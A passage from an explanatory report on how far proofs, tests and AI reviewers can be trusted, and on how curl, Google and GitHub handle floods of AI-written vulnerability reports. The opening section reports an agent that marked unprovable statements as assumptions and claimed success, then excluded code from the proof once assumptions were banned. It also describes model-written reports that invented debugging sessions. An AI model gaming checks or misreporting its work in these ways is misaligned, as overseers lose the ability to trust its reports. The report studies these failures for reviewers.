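Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. The software included encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, proved all 49,280 required statements, but the project still had defects that the proofs missed.

| Problem | Why the proof didn't reveal it | What revealed it |
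|---|---|---|
| A routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, encoded messages correctly only for the smallest setting | The proof covered run-time errors, such as overflows, but not whether the encoding was right | Published test values for the larger settings |
| The code for an SSH connection combined two values in the wrong order when making a key | The specification didn't include the order | The first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent program, failed |
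| An agent marked statements it couldn't prove as assumptions and reported success | GNATprove accepts an assumption without proof | Human review |

When Philipp banned such assumptions, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. Ye and colleagues' grader also found cheating in some failed attempts, including 14% of the specifications that their best agent left unproved. A reviewer who receives a proof should ask which assumptions it uses and which parts of the program it leaves out.

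Researchers may also make assumptions in good faith. In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues used axioms to describe the unchanged functions that a patch calls, because verifying them all would have taken too much work. For one fix to a plotting library, they assumed that a certain function returns all the points of a curve, in order. They ran the real functions on many inputs to look for violations. If an axiom is false on an input they didn't try, Lean can accept a proof whose conclusion is false for the real program.

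The proofs in SWE-Proof also cover versions of the code written for a verifier, not the ordinary Python that the project runs. For the reference solutions, Ma and colleagues compared the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of the three verifiers, this comparison required another translation, written by an agent, and they call that translation the weakest link in the guarantee. The guarantee for the actual patch therefore rests partly on testing and model judgement.

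Even a proof about the actual source code does not cover the compiler, which could introduce an error when it turns the source into machine code. Philipp also notes that a program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through the time it takes. He used timing tests to look for such leaks, but they can detect only leaks that occur during the tests.

### Translating a certificate into prose

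Many people who rely on a proof will read only a summary of it. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tested how accurate such summaries are. The proofs, called certificates, came from financial compliance processes, not code. A certificate might list the steps by which a process reaches a forbidden state, or it might list a set of states that the process can never leave.

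One model explained each certificate in English, another rebuilt the certificate from the explanation alone, and a program compared the result with the original. Across 420 certificates, the best of 16 model pairings produced a version with no false facts 76.1% of the time. The models misspelled the names of states, left states out of long lists and assigned states to the wrong part of the argument. A small model trained for the task reached 90.0%.

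The second model may have caused some of the errors by misreading correct explanations. The comparison also favours the small model, because the researchers ran it with 37 settings and used the results to choose among them. With its best single setting, it scored 61.7%, lower than the language models. In any case, a summary of a valid certificate can still be inaccurate. A developer who reads that "the proof shows the parser is safe" needs to read the formal statement to learn what "safe" covers. Amster and colleagues' blind translation carries the same risk, since its second model receives only the English version.

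### Evidence short of a proof

Most code has no formal specification, so reviewers usually rely on weaker evidence. A log of what a model examined can reveal gaps. If the log shows that a model approved a change to a login page without opening the file that checks passwords, a reviewer knows to look at that file. The tool that opens the files should write the log, because a list written by the model is another unverified claim. Even an accurate log doesn't show that the model understood what it opened.

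Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. Code that runs during testing can still be wrong. The earlier function returns `x[index]` if `index` is less than the buffer's length. Two tests, one with an index of 0 and one with an index equal to the length, run every line and both branches. Neither tries a negative index such as −1, which makes the function read outside the buffer.

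Ma and colleagues' results show how much a real test suite can miss. An auditor took each Opus 4.8 patch that passed the hidden tests and looked for an input on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' own. The pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2% of all tasks, so the audit overturned about 32% of the passing patches. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is the share of all 500 tasks.) Some of the differences may be harmless, since an issue can have more than one acceptable fix.

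The value of a clean result from static analysis, which examines code without running it, depends on the tool. A clean result from Semgrep means only that it found none of the patterns it was set to look for. GNATprove tries to prove that certain errors, such as overflows and reads outside a buffer, can't happen for any input, and reports each operation where it can't. A clean result from GNATprove rules out those errors in the code it analysed, provided any assumptions behind the proof hold. For many of Philipp's modules, the proof establishes only the absence of these errors. That is valuable for security, but it wouldn't reveal that a program lets one user read another's files.

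A reviewer's approval can also count as evidence if someone has measured how often that reviewer misses bugs. A team can plant known bugs in some changes, mix them with sound changes, and record how many of each the reviewer approves. The team needs both figures because a reviewer that rejects everything never misses a bug.

In Jin and Chen's experiment, an approval from Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the verdict-only prompt had a likelihood ratio of about 31 on HumanEval and about 6 on MBPP. If one solution in ten were buggy, about 0.4% of the approved solutions would be buggy on HumanEval and about 1.7% on MBPP. Approval was about five times stronger evidence on HumanEval than on MBPP, even though both are collections of short Python exercises. A miss rate measured on such exercises is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will review the code of a company's payment system.

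The number of planted bugs also matters. If a team plants 29 bugs, a reviewer that misses 10% of bugs would still catch all of them about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need to plant about 300 bugs, and the reviewer would have to catch them all.

The planted bugs also have to resemble the ones the team worries about. Swapping `<` for `<=` is easy to automate, but a reviewer that catches every such swap may still miss an absent permission check that is only evident from another file. Reintroducing bugs that the project's developers once fixed is more realistic. But if the fixes are public, a model may recognise them from its training data, so bugs from a private repository make a fairer test.

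## What do maintainers and bug-bounty programmes now require of AI-written reports?

Anyone can send a vulnerability report to an open-source project, and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, must then check whether it is correct. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program whose rejected reports Liu and colleagues used, have published figures on this work for years. Their security team has seven members. From April 2019 to January 2026, curl had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities.

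### Crashes that never happened

In *curl bug-bounty stats*, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg counted 477 reports over the bounty's first five and a half years. Of these, 73 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 92 (19%) described ordinary bugs and 311 (65%) described neither. The team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes, but a long, good-looking one took much longer to debunk, whether a person or an AI had written it.

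Such reports became common in 2025. By July, about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning junk written by a model, and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one of these reports, which blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened and quoted a made-up debugging session and made-up processor register contents. Because debugger output can be invented, it isn't evidence of a crash until someone else runs the program and gets the same result.

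In his weekly email of 16 January 2026, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours and that the year's total had already reached 20. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The bounty ended on 31 January, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It had paid over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share of reports the team could confirm had fallen from above 15% to below 5%.

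### Better reports, and too many of them

curl also left HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes, but went back in March 2026 without the rewards. By then the reports had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Another 30% described lesser bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, an article in a Swedish electronics magazine.

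The team soon had more reports than it could handle. It accepted none in July, which Stenberg (2026) presented in *curl summer of bliss* as a holiday for the maintainers. In October, Stenberg (2026) described the reports in *ignore the slop* as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Each was hundreds of lines long and often repeated itself.

Calling the reports "accurate" needs some qualification, because about 55% of those in the April figures described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Stenberg later put the average share of ordinary bugs at about 43% for most of 2026, which would still leave roughly 40% describing neither if the share of vulnerabilities stayed near 15%. Some of these were probably duplicates or descriptions of documented behaviour, so they were not necessarily inventions like those of 2025.

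### Right about the bug, wrong about security

On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for flaws. They came with written reports and reproducers, which are scripts or programs that trigger the reported behaviour. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts:

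| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 reports under the bounty | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | about 30% | about 55% |
| 45 findings from OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% (5) | 80% (36) | 9% (4) |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. One of the other four findings recommended that curl replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

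A reproducible bug, like a crash, is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to harm a user. The curl team treated a bug in handling cookies, the small pieces of data that a website asks a client to store and send back, as a vulnerability, for example. The bug let a site at `example.co.uk.`, with a dot at the end, set a cookie for everything under `co.uk.`, and curl would later send that cookie to unrelated sites there.

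Many AI-assisted reports fail the test because they rely on a sequence of options that no real application is likely to use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so a developer would notice it before release, or behaviour that the documentation already warns about. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), the curl team accepted one, found that three described documented limits, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. A model can trace the code correctly in all these cases and still give the wrong verdict, because the verdict depends on how people use the program and what its developers have promised.

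Experts also find it hard to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In an email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug. The curl team had raised its threshold for the lowest severity before it judged the 45 findings, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with earlier rates.

A few weeks earlier, the same scanner had found one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed and, under rare conditions, run the attacker's code. The report included a complete set-up for reproducing the problem, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

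### Google's different experience

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as Go and Angular. Google explained that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts some product vulnerability reports through its cloud programme and has promised an update in early 2027.

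Three weeks later, Stenberg said the reports to curl were typically accurate. Rewards might explain the difference, since Google was still paying for reports and curl had stopped. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of curl's earlier trouble. But reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly in the year when reports to curl rose sharply.

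By April 2026, Stenberg mainly credited better tools for the improvement. According to Elektroniktidningen, he wrote on LinkedIn that HackerOne had done little that could explain it and that projects outside HackerOne had seen it too. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, had confirmed the trend to him. This is good evidence that ending the bounty was not the main cause. However, the people writing to Google in October presumably had the same tools, so better tools can't explain why most of their reports were invalid.

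The quality of reports also depends on who sends them. In a press release, the security company AISLE (2026) says it sent curl 29 findings in August, of which the maintainers judged 28 valid. The release quotes Stenberg crediting the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. Stenberg told subscribers in an email on 5 September that most of the issues then in curl's queue came from AISLE. One careful submitter can therefore considerably raise the average quality of the reports a project receives.

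Part of the difference may also come from what people mean by "valid". A programme that pays only for vulnerabilities could reject 40 of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, and its managers could fairly say that the vast majority were not valid. Stenberg looked at the same findings and concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The most plausible explanation is that better tools help careful people write better reports, while a reward still attracts people who forward whatever a model produces and lose very little if a report is rejected. This explanation would be much less plausible if Google reopened the programme without rewards and the invalid reports kept coming.

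### The cost of checking

Working demonstrations used to be hard for reporters to produce, but according to Stenberg one now takes "a prompt or two". Checking a report still takes people's time. In 2025, three or four members of the curl team spent 30 minutes to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 5% of reports are real vulnerabilities, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for each one it confirms, and if 15% are real, it spends 10 to 80.

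These estimates are based on all reports taking equally long to check, but Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer. He wrote in an email of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports had been arriving per day. Even at 1.5 hours each, checking them would take 15 hours a day for a team in which some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

His slides also quote an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and a team would probably not read every minor finding, but even a tenth of the review cost would be about 40 times the price of the scan.

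Projects traditionally owed people who reported vulnerabilities a quick response and public credit, in return for scarce insight and for keeping the flaw secret until there was a fix. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for Google's Go language, argues that the insight is no longer scarce because maintainers and attackers can run the same models. He says the bottleneck is now assessing which findings are real, and that an outsider can't meaningfully help with this unless the maintainers already trust them, since a stranger's report is about as reliable as a model's raw output.

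AISLE's results count somewhat against the first part of Valsorda's argument. The company says that other AI security systems had reported no additional vulnerabilities in curl before it sent its 29 findings, so not everyone gets the same results. His point about trust is strongest for reports that contain only prose, since maintainers can run a crashing input themselves, whoever sent it.

### Which rules make the submitter do the work?

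In May 2026, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown announced that people who use AI must validate their findings before submitting them to GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. A complete report must also include a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete effect on security. GitHub closes reports in categories it has already ruled out, which can damage the submitter's reputation score on HackerOne.

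Requiring a proof of concept should stop reports like the one with the made-up debugging session. It is less useful against exaggerated claims, since most of OSS Scanner's findings were not vulnerabilities even though they came with reproducers. GitHub's requirement that reports show a concrete effect on security addresses exaggeration more directly, but its staff still have to judge whether the effect is real.

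curl asks for similar things in its advice to reporters. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg recommends a reproducer, a patch, and a first paragraph in which a person briefly explains the problem and the harm it can do. He calls the paragraph a reality check, because someone who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw. A model could write the paragraph too, so it proves little by itself. A reproducer saves the maintainers more work. If it is missing, they have to build one, because they need it to confirm the problem and to test the fix.

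Other changes reduce or spread the maintainers' work without giving more of it to submitters:

- **Ending rewards.** curl removed a reason to send poor reports, but each report that arrives takes as long to check as before.
- **Closing the inbox.** Google's freeze and curl's month off saved the reviewers' time, but they also turned away any real vulnerabilities that people would have reported. curl's pause only postponed some of the work.
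- **Working in public.** Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to post all but the most serious reports on its public issue tracker. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time. He hopes that more people will share the work.

A project could charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report proved sound. Stenberg has considered this but prefers not to do it. International payments and disputed charges would create extra work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Reputation scores are easier to run, but a newcomer with a bad score can open another account.

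None of these rules does much to reduce duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Even if every one of those reports included a valid proof of concept, someone would still have to work out that they describe the same bug. Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to also read the documentation and write a patch. This would shift more of the work to them and might discourage those who only forward a model's output, but several people could still send patches for the same bug.

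Code contributions have been easier to control. In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI-written pull requests were not a problem for curl, because about 200 automated checks could test each one before a person looked at it. By October, the number of these pull requests had risen steeply, and curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Their quality was uneven, and many contributors answered the maintainers with long model-written explanations. Stenberg suspects that some do this because they don't understand the changes their agents made.
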